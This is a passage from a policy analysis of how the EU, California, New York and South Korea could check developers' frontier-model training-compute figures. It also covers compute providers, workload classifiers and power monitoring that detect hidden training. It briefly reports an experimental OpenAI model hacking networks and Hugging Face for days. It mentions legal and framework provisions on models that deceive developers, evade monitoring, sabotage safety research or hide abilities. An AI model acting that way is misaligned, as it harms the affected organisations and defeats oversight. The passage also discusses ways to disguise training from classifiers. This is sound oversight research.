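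In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, which would increase the office's total staff by about a quarter, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Whether this is enough depends mostly on how many models are above the threshold. The Joint Research Centre study's forecast ranges from 25 to 2,007. A compliance team of 34 could follow 25 models closely, but with 2,007 it would have about 59 models per person and couldn't do much more than file the notices. If the Commission raised the threshold, as the study recommended, each official would have more time per model.

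The office is also getting technical help. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become the office's lead scientific adviser. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents. In September the Commission was building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026) on the German trade site etailment, which relayed a report by Heise.

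All of this will help the Commission judge what models do. But to check a compute figure, it would need people who can read a training cluster's logs and compare them with billing and electricity records. None of the published plans mentions this kind of audit, though the staff who evaluate models may well be able to learn how to do it.

### Should the Commission fine companies early?

Before enforcement began, a group of researchers and campaigners urged the Commission in an open letter to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime would lose credibility if the Commission didn't use penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". By her count, only about 35 people were working on enforcement, so she wanted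 the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

The Commission has so far preferred dialogue to using its formal powers. An official told Soares that the AI Office wanted to keep up a "constructive dialogue", and the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". The Commission would use formal powers if dialogue proved insufficient.

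There is a decent case for this approach, because the rules are new, several of them are unclear, and a small office depends on companies to explain their own technology. A company that expects a fine for every admission will have its lawyers write guarded answers. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted by Help Net Security, expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened with earlier EU rules on data protection and network security. He thinks companies have more to fear from an order to stop using a system than from a fine.

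American politics also makes penalties riskier for the EU. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers the AI Office would be likely to fine are American.

But the Commission's own experience suggests that dialogue alone is not enough. Larger developers held back information while the Commission had no power to compel them, and after the summer's incidents it found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered inadequate. Its tone has since hardened, and in September a spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control.

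On compute, the two sides could agree more in practice than they do in principle. Dialogue suits a developer that has miscounted or misread the guidelines, and fining it for a first mistake would mostly discourage others from admitting theirs. But dialogue does nothing about a company like Birch, which doesn't want to talk. A substantial fine makes sense for Birch, but the AI Office first has to discover that a notice is missing. It could do that without settling the argument about penalties, by sending every company with a large model on the European market a request for its compute figure and the records behind it.

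## Do American state laws and South Korea's law check the figure?

California, New York and South Korea all set their threshold at 10^26 operations, but none of them has a routine way to check whether a developer has crossed it. The two state laws don't require companies to report the figure. They use it to determine which companies must publish safety documents and report accidents, and each company calculates its own compute. A company that arrives at 0.95 × 10^26 files nothing and doesn't have to show anyone the calculation. South Korea requires companies above the threshold to report to a ministry, but the report covers safety measures, and companies below the threshold don't have to file one.

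### Who the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that level, and it adds duties for large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. It also counted a smaller model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from one. The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, uses California's tests instead.

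The spending test had an advantage for enforcement because spending appears in invoices and audited accounts, while a count of operations depends on the company's own logs. The distillation clause would also have covered some models that the European counting method leaves out.

California and New York now share wording that mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 0.6 × 10^26 operations for training and another 2 × 10^26 to generate private training text. The European method would count all 2.6 × 10^26. In either state, the developer could argue that only the 0.6 × 10^26 counts, which would leave it outside the law.

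| Duty | California, since January 2026 | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new or substantially changed model | Public, by the day of release | Same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Public; yearly review | Same |
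| Summary of risks from using models internally (large developers) | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to |
| Registration (large developers) | None | At least every two years |
| Maximum penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Neither state requires the report to include training compute.

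The penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. Suppose Birch, the hypothetical company that never files, is funded by investors and has no revenue. If it keeps the model for its own use, neither law requires it to publish anything, though it would have to report a critical safety incident. If it releases the model without a transparency report, it breaks both laws, but neither law's penalty clause applies to it.

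### What California would have to prove

The revenue test includes the whole corporate group's revenue, so it can also cover a company that is new to AI. For example, a car maker with billions in revenue might train its first large model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but count only 0.95 × 10^26, perhaps in good faith, and release the model without a framework or a transparency report.

To fine the car maker, California's Attorney General would have to show that the true total was above 10^26. SB 53 doesn't create a right to inspect training logs or demand a data centre's invoices. The Attorney General could use the office's general powers and, once a lawsuit had begun, require the company to hand over documents, but would need some evidence to start the lawsuit. Outside estimates are usually accurate only to within a factor of two, which would put this model anywhere from 0.55 to 2.2 × 10^26.

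SB 53 also bans materially false statements, but only those about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. A false compute figure might not fall into any of these categories. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

An employee could tell the Attorney General what the logs show. But SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who runs the training cluster may not have that responsibility, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

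California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year and recommend changes, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer" and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply.

Outsiders can't easily check a compute forecast, and they can't test a model's abilities until it is trained. A developer's revenue is easier to check and is available before training, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

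The public will learn little from the filings. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature a yearly report on incidents, with the information anonymised and combined. It doesn't have to list the companies that consider themselves covered.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

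In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The allegation concerned OpenAI's safety framework, not its compute. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, as Fortune (2026) reported. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

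OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model, in which it said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (Fortune). It is unconfirmed whether the Attorney General investigated or the complaint had any other result.

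OpenAI may be right about what it meant. But a company that writes its own rules and then explains them in the report accompanying a release has a considerable advantage in this kind of dispute. SB 53 limits that advantage a little by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days and justify it.

The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published the framework and the safety report, which anyone could compare. Nobody outside the company could bring a similar complaint about compute, since SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish the figure or the calculation behind it.

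### New York's register

New York goes further than California by making large developers register. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts, but it doesn't have to include training compute.

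The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", meaning New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT could therefore easily add a question to the form about the compute used for each company's largest model and the data centres that supplied it. The penalty for false information would then apply to the answer. This wouldn't catch a company that never registers, but it would give officials a figure to compare with billing records.

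DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, is the deputy director responsible for the RAISE Act. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks and will test advanced systems independently. On 17 November, state Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York will therefore start with more enforcement staff than the law's text alone would suggest, though none of these announcements mentions checking compute.

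DIGIT must also publish a list of registered developers. Researchers could find missing filings by comparing the list with the companies known to be training large models. The listed companies will share the cost of running the office, so they may have a small financial reason to point out a competitor that should be paying too.

A company may be absent from the list for legitimate reasons. It may be below the compute or revenue threshold, or it may have no frontier model in New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If a company claims to be below the 10^26 compute threshold, DIGIT will need evidence to show otherwise.

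National Law Review advises developers to write a memorandum that records their "computing assumptions" and explains whether the law covers them. Investigators would find such a document very helpful, but this is only a lawyer's advice on good practice.

A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which DIGIT can itself impose after a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, or about 0.35% of Clark's $104 million figure for the cost of a training run at the threshold. When the portal opened, a spokeswoman wouldn't explain how the state would act against companies that don't register, Infobae reported.

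The Attorney General can seek much larger sums for missing safety documents, under the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). If a large developer released three models in New York without a framework or any transparency reports, a court might count four violations, with a maximum penalty of $10 million, compared with $4 million in California.

The RAISE Act was tougher before lawmakers brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the earlier maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. The first version also required a yearly independent audit, which the final one dropped. (Illinois's SB 315 does require audits.)

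The Attorney General also lost some access. The first version let developers redact the safety plans they published but gave the Attorney General access to the full text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version requires developers to keep the full text for five years, but its section on published documents doesn't give officials a right to see it.

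DIGIT could make up for some of this by writing rules, and MultiState reports that it may consider additional reporting requirements. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that Hochul wants to build on the law, perhaps with safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A rule requiring companies just below the threshold to explain their compute count would help most with missing reports, but it might need new legislation because the law's definitions start at 10^26 operations.

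### Can states use other laws?

Most states have no frontier AI law, but their attorneys general can still investigate AI companies under consumer-protection laws. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks and spent days hacking another AI company, Hugging Face. The state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, warned OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. The Iowa Attorney General's Office led the 15-state coalition that sent it.

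Alabama opened its own investigation later that month. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the investigation aims to determine whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke the state's consumer-protection laws. It is unconfirmed whether Alabama or the coalition has taken the matter to court.

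SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack to California, because a hack that takes several days and hurts nobody could fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of that definition depends on someone dying or being hurt, or on a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

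Consumer law applies to companies of any size, however much compute they use, but the attorneys general acted on facts that were already public. A missing report about a training run doesn't directly harm any consumer, so nobody would complain about it. A false compute figure in a company's advertising would be a better target, if the state could show it misled customers about something that mattered to them.

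### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The decree from the Ministry of Science and ICT counts training compute cumulatively and classes any system that reaches the threshold as "high-performance AI", with no revenue test. According to Cooley (2026), companies that operate these systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report how they do so.

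The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, though South Korean officials described their country's as the first legal safety duties for frontier AI anywhere, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The lawyer Andrew Eichen notes that the Korean Act gives little detail on what companies have to do. It is unconfirmed whether the report to the ministry must include a compute figure, but a company that counts itself below the threshold doesn't have to submit the report.

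Unlike either state law, South Korea's law lets the ministry carry out a "fact-finding investigation" of a company, and a complaint can prompt one. The draft decree of September 2025 let the ministry skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if it judged that the complainant was seeking personal gain or trying to obstruct officials, according to Asia Business Daily.

That exception prevents companies from using investigations to harass each other, but it could discourage useful tips. Competitors are among the few outsiders who can tell that a model is too good for the compute its developer claims to have used, and they usually stand to gain from reporting it. The exception's effect depends largely on how the ministry defines personal gain.

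Foreign developers must appoint a representative in South Korea to deal with the government, as CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) explains. The ministry can write to this representative, which can be a law firm, if it suspects that an American or Chinese company has failed to report, but the training logs will probably still be abroad.

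The ministry planned from the start to guide companies before fining them, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. When the law took effect, the government promised a grace period of at least a year, so companies had no reason to expect fines before late January 2027. The maximum fine in the Act as passed is also very small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), or 0.02% of Clark's cost estimate for a training run at the threshold. A foreign company might worry more about its reputation with Korean customers and officials.

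### Which law would notice?

| Law | Must the developer report its compute? | How could officials notice a missing filing? | How could they notice a false count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | A known company has published no framework or transparency report, or an employee comes forward | An employee comes forward, or a lawsuit produces the logs |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, but DIGIT could add the question to its registration form | A known company is missing from the public list | As in California; DIGIT could also check billing records if it obtained them |
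| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Unconfirmed | A complaint or the ministry's own suspicion leads to an investigation | An investigation obtains the records |

States have a reasonable case for leaving the figure out. The most important companies are easy to identify. Officials don't need training logs to know that the RAISE Act is meant for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the revenue test narrows the field further. A state that doesn't collect compute figures or cluster locations also doesn't have to protect them from spies. The need to protect such data was a serious problem with the 2024 federal proposal.

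This works as long as the largest developers are the only ones worth watching. It works less well for a car maker training its first large model, or a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. The compute count decides whether the law applies to developers like these, and they are the ones officials are least likely to know about. Asking for a single figure on New York's form would take little effort, and DIGIT could leave out the question about data centres if secrecy is the concern.

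### Federal pressure on the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or Congress to override it. New York finished amending the RAISE Act and opened its portal after Trump signed the order.

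The order could still make enforcement harder. A developer that California sued could argue that federal law takes precedence, and the state might have to spend years in court to collect $1 million. An attorney general with limited staff may prefer to wait for a clearer case, such as a company that has published nothing, rather than start with a dispute over whether a model used 0.95 × 10^26 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

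SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The contract exception could matter for companies that do secret work for the government. California and New York can both let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting system, if one is created, but New York would still require them to send copies of their reports to DIGIT.

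## Could data-centre operators do the checking?

A data-centre operator's billing records show who rented its chips, how many and for how long, but neither the AI Office nor the American states collect those records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving these operators, known as compute providers, an official role between AI developers and regulators.

They wrote while Executive Order 14110 was in force and found "no verification methods specified" for the reports it required. They offered their own proposal as a starting point for debate, not a finished policy.

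### Four jobs for a compute provider

Under the proposal, providers would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. As securers, they would protect model weights and other secrets from theft. Many already guard their buildings and networks well enough to stop opportunists, but Heim and colleagues think these defences would almost certainly fail against government-backed hackers. As record keepers, they would store each large customer's identity and computing use, and hand over these records when the law required it.

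Verifying takes more effort, because the provider has to compare what a customer claims with what the hardware did. The comparison would catch Alder, the hypothetical company that understates its compute. A regulator that doubted Alder's report could ask the provider to check it, much as a tax office audits selected returns.

Birch is a harder case because it files no report, and the enforcing role matters more here. A provider could refuse to supply enough chips for a reportable run until the customer proved that it had notified the government. To train without reporting, Birch would then have to forge the proof or lie to the provider about what it wanted the chips for. No law now in force has a rule like this.

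The model for this scheme is banking. Banks establish who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments, so the authorities do not have to watch every account themselves. Few firms can host a frontier training run, so the scheme would involve fewer companies than banking does. But while banks report mainly on outside customers, Google would also have to report on itself, because it supplies computing power to its own AI teams.

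### What a bill can prove

Compute accounting means measuring how much computation a customer or a job has used. The simplest version takes the number of chips and hours from the billing records and puts them into the hardware formula, assuming full utilisation. The result is the most computation the customer could have used.

Suppose a customer rents 60,000 H100s for 90 days. That is about 130 million chip-hours, or $259 million at Clark's rate of $2 per hour. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, the chips could perform about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. At 34% utilisation they would perform about 1.6 × 10^26. (With 8-bit numbers the ceiling roughly doubles, and an invoice doesn't reveal the format.)

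Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10^26 operations needs this same fleet of 60,000 chips, also for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That seems to be too many chips. About 38,000 would be enough for a 90-day run, or all 60,000 could finish in 57 days.

An operator can't tell from the bill whether the customer had anything to report. At 34% utilisation, the same bill could be for one reportable training run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, two runs of half that size that each fall below the American threshold, or 90 days of serving a finished model to the public.

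Bills are much better for ruling out that a customer reached 10^26 operations than for proving that it did. With 16-bit numbers, a customer would need at least about 13,000 H100s to reach that total in 90 days, even at an impossible 100% utilisation. With 8-bit numbers, the minimum is about 6,500. A provider can therefore rule out almost all its customers from their invoices alone, as long as it keeps a running total for those who stay longer than 90 days.

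Measurements from the hardware give a more precise figure. Each chip has performance counters that record how many instructions it has executed. The provider can also measure how much data moves in and out of each chip's memory, how much passes between machines, and how much power the machines draw. Power is the least precise of these measures because it doesn't rise in proportion to the computation done, and moving data also uses energy.

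These measurements still give only an upper limit, because some of the operations may have had nothing to do with the model. A counter also includes the repeated calculations that the European method leaves out, so its total can be up to a third higher than the figure the developer should report.

### Telling training from other work

To find out which of the three explanations for the $259 million bill is true, the provider needs workload classification: working out from technical data what kind of job the chips are doing. An order for tens of thousands of chips joined by a very fast network is already a strong hint.

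A running job leaves other traces. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep its chips working at a fairly constant rate, pass data between machines in recognisable patterns, and exchange little data with the internet. A service that answers the public's questions should differ on all three counts. They interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and learned that providers often already collect such data to improve how their services run.

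| Evidence | Do providers already have it? | Could a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, at least some providers | Yes, but the job would probably run less efficiently |
| Activity inside each chip | Some do | Yes, but the job would probably run less efficiently |
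| The customer's code and data | No, and providers are not supposed to look | Not applicable |

Under the proposed procedure, the provider first lists which of its hardware set-ups could train a frontier model. It then gathers examples of known jobs on those set-ups and uses them to define what training looks like, either with simple cut-offs or by training a classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs into types. When a customer wants one of the listed set-ups, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks it to declare what the chips are for. The provider uses the classifier to test the declaration, and staff follow up any unclear results.

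This is a sensible design because the classifier only has to check the customer's declaration, not identify every job from scratch. It can flag a customer who claims to be running a chatbot but seems to be training a model. A customer caught this way has also made a false statement.

### How accurate is the classification?

In a 2022 study that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers reached 95% accuracy at telling AI jobs apart across ten model designs, using more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. Heim and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over to a commercial data centre. Researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, so the examples were tidier than real ones would be.

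They also worry, with reason, that a 5% error rate is too high. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are reportable training runs, and its classifier correctly labels 95% of the reportable runs and 95% of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 of the others. Roughly five out of six flags would be false, and each would mean questioning a paying customer.

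More recent work has raised the accuracy and tried to deal with customers who cheat. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a probe around the electrical supply and recorded the current in 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, the point in each training step when the software changes the model's parameters.

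With an error rate of 3%, the provider in the example would still raise about 30 false alarms, compared with ten real cases. The 97% figure also applies to jobs that nobody had tried to hide. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a further 680 traces to test four ways of making training look like inference.

Their method also has the advantage of using a probe on the cable instead of the chips' own software readings, which an operator can fake or replace with old ones. The probe's readings are harder to fake, but someone independent has to attach it and make sure it stays there.

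*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead relies on the hardware's own readings and trains its classifier on disguised training jobs from the start. Of its 93 training jobs, 59 were disguised as inference or as something other than machine learning. It also used 40 inference jobs and 19 unrelated ones, for a total of more than 1,400 records and 100 hours of readings.

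The same paper shows why readings should add little overhead. An earlier method, WAVE, identified inference jobs with 87% to 93% accuracy, but collecting the detailed measurements it needed added an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%. If that means running time, a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. No provider could slow a customer's three-month training run that much, but a spot check of a few seconds might be tolerable.

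Disguising a training run also usually makes it less efficient, and Heim and colleagues argue that on a run costing tens of millions of dollars, the waste may be enough to deter customers. That depends on what the customer is trying to avoid. Few companies would waste 20% of a $104 million run to escape New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, but a company might do so if it expected the government to stop the run altogether.

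Classifiers will also need constant upkeep, because training methods and chips change, and so do the traces they leave. A classifier built on 2024 models can't be trusted on 2026 models until someone has retested it.

### When the developer owns the data centre

The proposal works best when the provider and the developer are independent of each other, but frontier developers often have close ties to their providers. Google trains models in its own data centres. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon, so Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain from their partners' progress. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

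Heim and colleagues write that these arrangements create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They would not let a company escape the rules by calling its computing "internal". They suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and direct inspections by the regulator. Providers might also need a licence, and a government registry of advanced chips would make it harder to leave a cluster unreported. In the longer term, they would consider rules to keep providers independent of their customers and competition law to limit the closest partnerships.

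Most of these are good ideas, but they rely on someone other than the provider to do the checking. If an inspector has to visit Google's data centre to confirm Google's figure, the inspector is verifying it, and Google has only kept decent records. It is still worth requiring providers by law to keep such records, since a company's own AI team may never receive an invoice for the computing power it uses.

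Even a provider with no stake in its customer is not fully independent of it. Any cloud firm would hate to lose the customer with the $259 million bill, and a firm known for reporting its customers may lose several. A legal duty to report helps because the provider can tell customers that the law requires it, and its competitors are under the same duty.

Measurements from someone outside both companies may be more promising. A data centre's electricity passes through a meter, and training and inference use power differently. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain that AI puts on power networks, describes training as a large and fairly steady load that can last from days to months. At times during training, many of the chips go idle, and the site's power falls within seconds towards 20% to 25% of its full level before recovering just as fast. The load from inference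 varies randomly because it depends on what users ask for.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how to find one big training run in the total for a whole site. It writes the AI load at time t as

P(t) = P_main(t) + ΣP_tr(t) + ΣP_ft(t)

where P_main is the power of the dominant run, P_tr that of each smaller training run and P_ft that of each fine-tuning job. Because training repeats the same steps, P_main has a regular beat. The comparison case is the same site with the big run replaced by inference that has an equal share of peak power.

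Detection is harder because the smaller training runs also have beats in the same range as the big one's. A detector has to tell a strong beat from several weak ones and follow the main beat as it drifts. In the paper, inference has an equal share of peak power but a lower average, so a site without a big run also uses somewhat less electricity overall.

If this works on real sites, a regulator could learn from the power company that a large training run was probably under way at a data centre whose owner had reported none. Birch's runs could be detected this way even if it owned every chip it used, unless it also generated its own electricity. But power draw rises and falls in much the same way during a run of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP as during one of 1.1 × 10^26. Power data could therefore help the regulator decide which sites to ask about, but would be a poor way to determine how much compute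 a run used.

### Several providers

A developer might also split a run between providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount. Criminals do the same with banks when they break up one large payment into several small ones, a practice called "structuring".

Heim and colleagues reply that splitting work across providers to stay below the threshold would be hard for the largest training runs. Few providers can supply enough chips, and a new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's largest models, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. They also want providers to track how fast a customer is computing as well as its total compute. A customer that moves from provider to provider may never reach the threshold with any of them, but providers could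 still identify it by the size of the cluster it rents.

The argument about ten providers holds for a model at ten times the threshold, but a developer could split a run slightly above the threshold between just two. The argument also depends on the threshold rising as frontier models use more compute, and the European threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP. Far more firms can supply a share of a run that size than a share of a frontier run.

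The remaining option is for providers to share information. Heim and colleagues suggest a secure system for this, but accept that competitors who exchange customer details may breach antitrust law. The regulator could avoid this problem by collecting each provider's totals and adding them up itself. But that conflicts with another of their suggestions, that providers protect privacy by contacting the government only when they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. If a training run is split so that each provider's share looks innocent, none of them has grounds to report it, and nobody sees the whole run. A short routine report on the few customers with thousands of chips would close this gap, although it would reveal more about those customers.

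### Confidentiality and cost

Developers guard their training methods closely, and a provider that watched their jobs in detail could learn a good deal about those methods. Heim and colleagues would bar providers from reading a customer's code or data. Their scheme relies on chip counts, power readings and traffic volumes, which providers mostly collect anyway. They acknowledge that some of these measurements could still reveal details of the customer's data, so the provider's terms of service would have to state what it collects and why.

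Because of this restraint, a provider can't confirm whether a developer trained a model mainly on biological sequences, for which Executive Order 14110 set a lower reporting threshold. It also can't identify discarded experiments without the customer's job records. Chips that can prove such facts without revealing the rest of the customer's work may eventually help.

Privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation are less of an obstacle than one might expect, because they protect people and place fewer limits on data about companies. Heim and colleagues are more concerned about governments abusing their access. They point out that China legally obliges companies to assist its intelligence services, and that in 2022 the United States used surveillance powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A foreign developer may reasonably worry about who will see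 the details of its training run.

Keeping records should cost little, since providers need most of them for billing. Classification would cost more, mainly because providers would need staff to build the classifiers and investigate the alarms. This would be a minor expense for Amazon or Microsoft, but a small cloud firm might decide not to host large training runs, leaving the largest providers with even more of the market. To prevent this, Heim and colleagues want public bodies to supply standards and free tools. They expect the effect on competition to be limited, because only firms that can host a frontier run would have any duties.

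### The American customer-identification proposal

The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud firms, based partly on Executive Order 14110. Firms and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of the people who ultimately owned it. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a very large model.

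The rule didn't cover American customers, so it would not have applied to Birch if Birch was an American company. It relied on a statute that lets the president control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency, which gave the department no such power over domestic customers. The government could have made a provider restrict an account or a whole country, but only in response to a pattern of malicious hacking, so it couldn't have made the provider stop a training run because the model might be dangerous.

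The main complaint was that the identity checks covered too many people. In 2023, before the department published its text, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications security criticised the idea of checking all foreign customers. According to Heim and colleagues, the committee objected that the checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy, and make American cloud firms less competitive. Heim and colleagues also note that relying on a permanent state of emergency could look like government overreach.

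They would instead have checked both foreign and American customers, but only those using enough compute for a frontier model. This is the better rule for checking compute reports because it covers a few dozen companies at most, rather than everyone abroad who rents a server, and it includes the American developers who were supposed to file the reports.

It is unconfirmed whether the department has withdrawn the proposal, finished it or simply left it alone since President Trump revoked the order.

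### Foreign providers and the rule of November 2026

American policy has since moved towards checking customers abroad, for a different reason. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The November 2026 export rule mentioned earlier is meant to stop this. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

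The licence requirement applies to data centres that give companies from China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an export-control measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch estimate that this is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to matter for a compute report.

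The rule also goes some way towards making providers keep records. A supplier has to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted companies, and National Law Review says the supplier is expected to keep evidence of the data centre's own identity checks. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping anything. The rule can cover chips already installed if their use changes. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

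Most of these checks concern who the customer is, but the rule can also depend on what the chips are doing. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is needed when anyone uses remote access to train models for the restricted companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. To claim that exemption honestly, somebody has to know that the chips are being used for a recommender system and not to train a language model. That requires workload classification, so the exemption gives data centres a commercial reason to get good at it.

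The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had also pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control such rentals. The bill would let the bureau license remote access and punish violations. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill in January by 369 votes to 22. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* confirms that the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bill will lapse in early January if the Senate doesn't act.

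Suppliers have started to enforce their own limits. Nvidia reportedly told buyers that it would stop selling to firms that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

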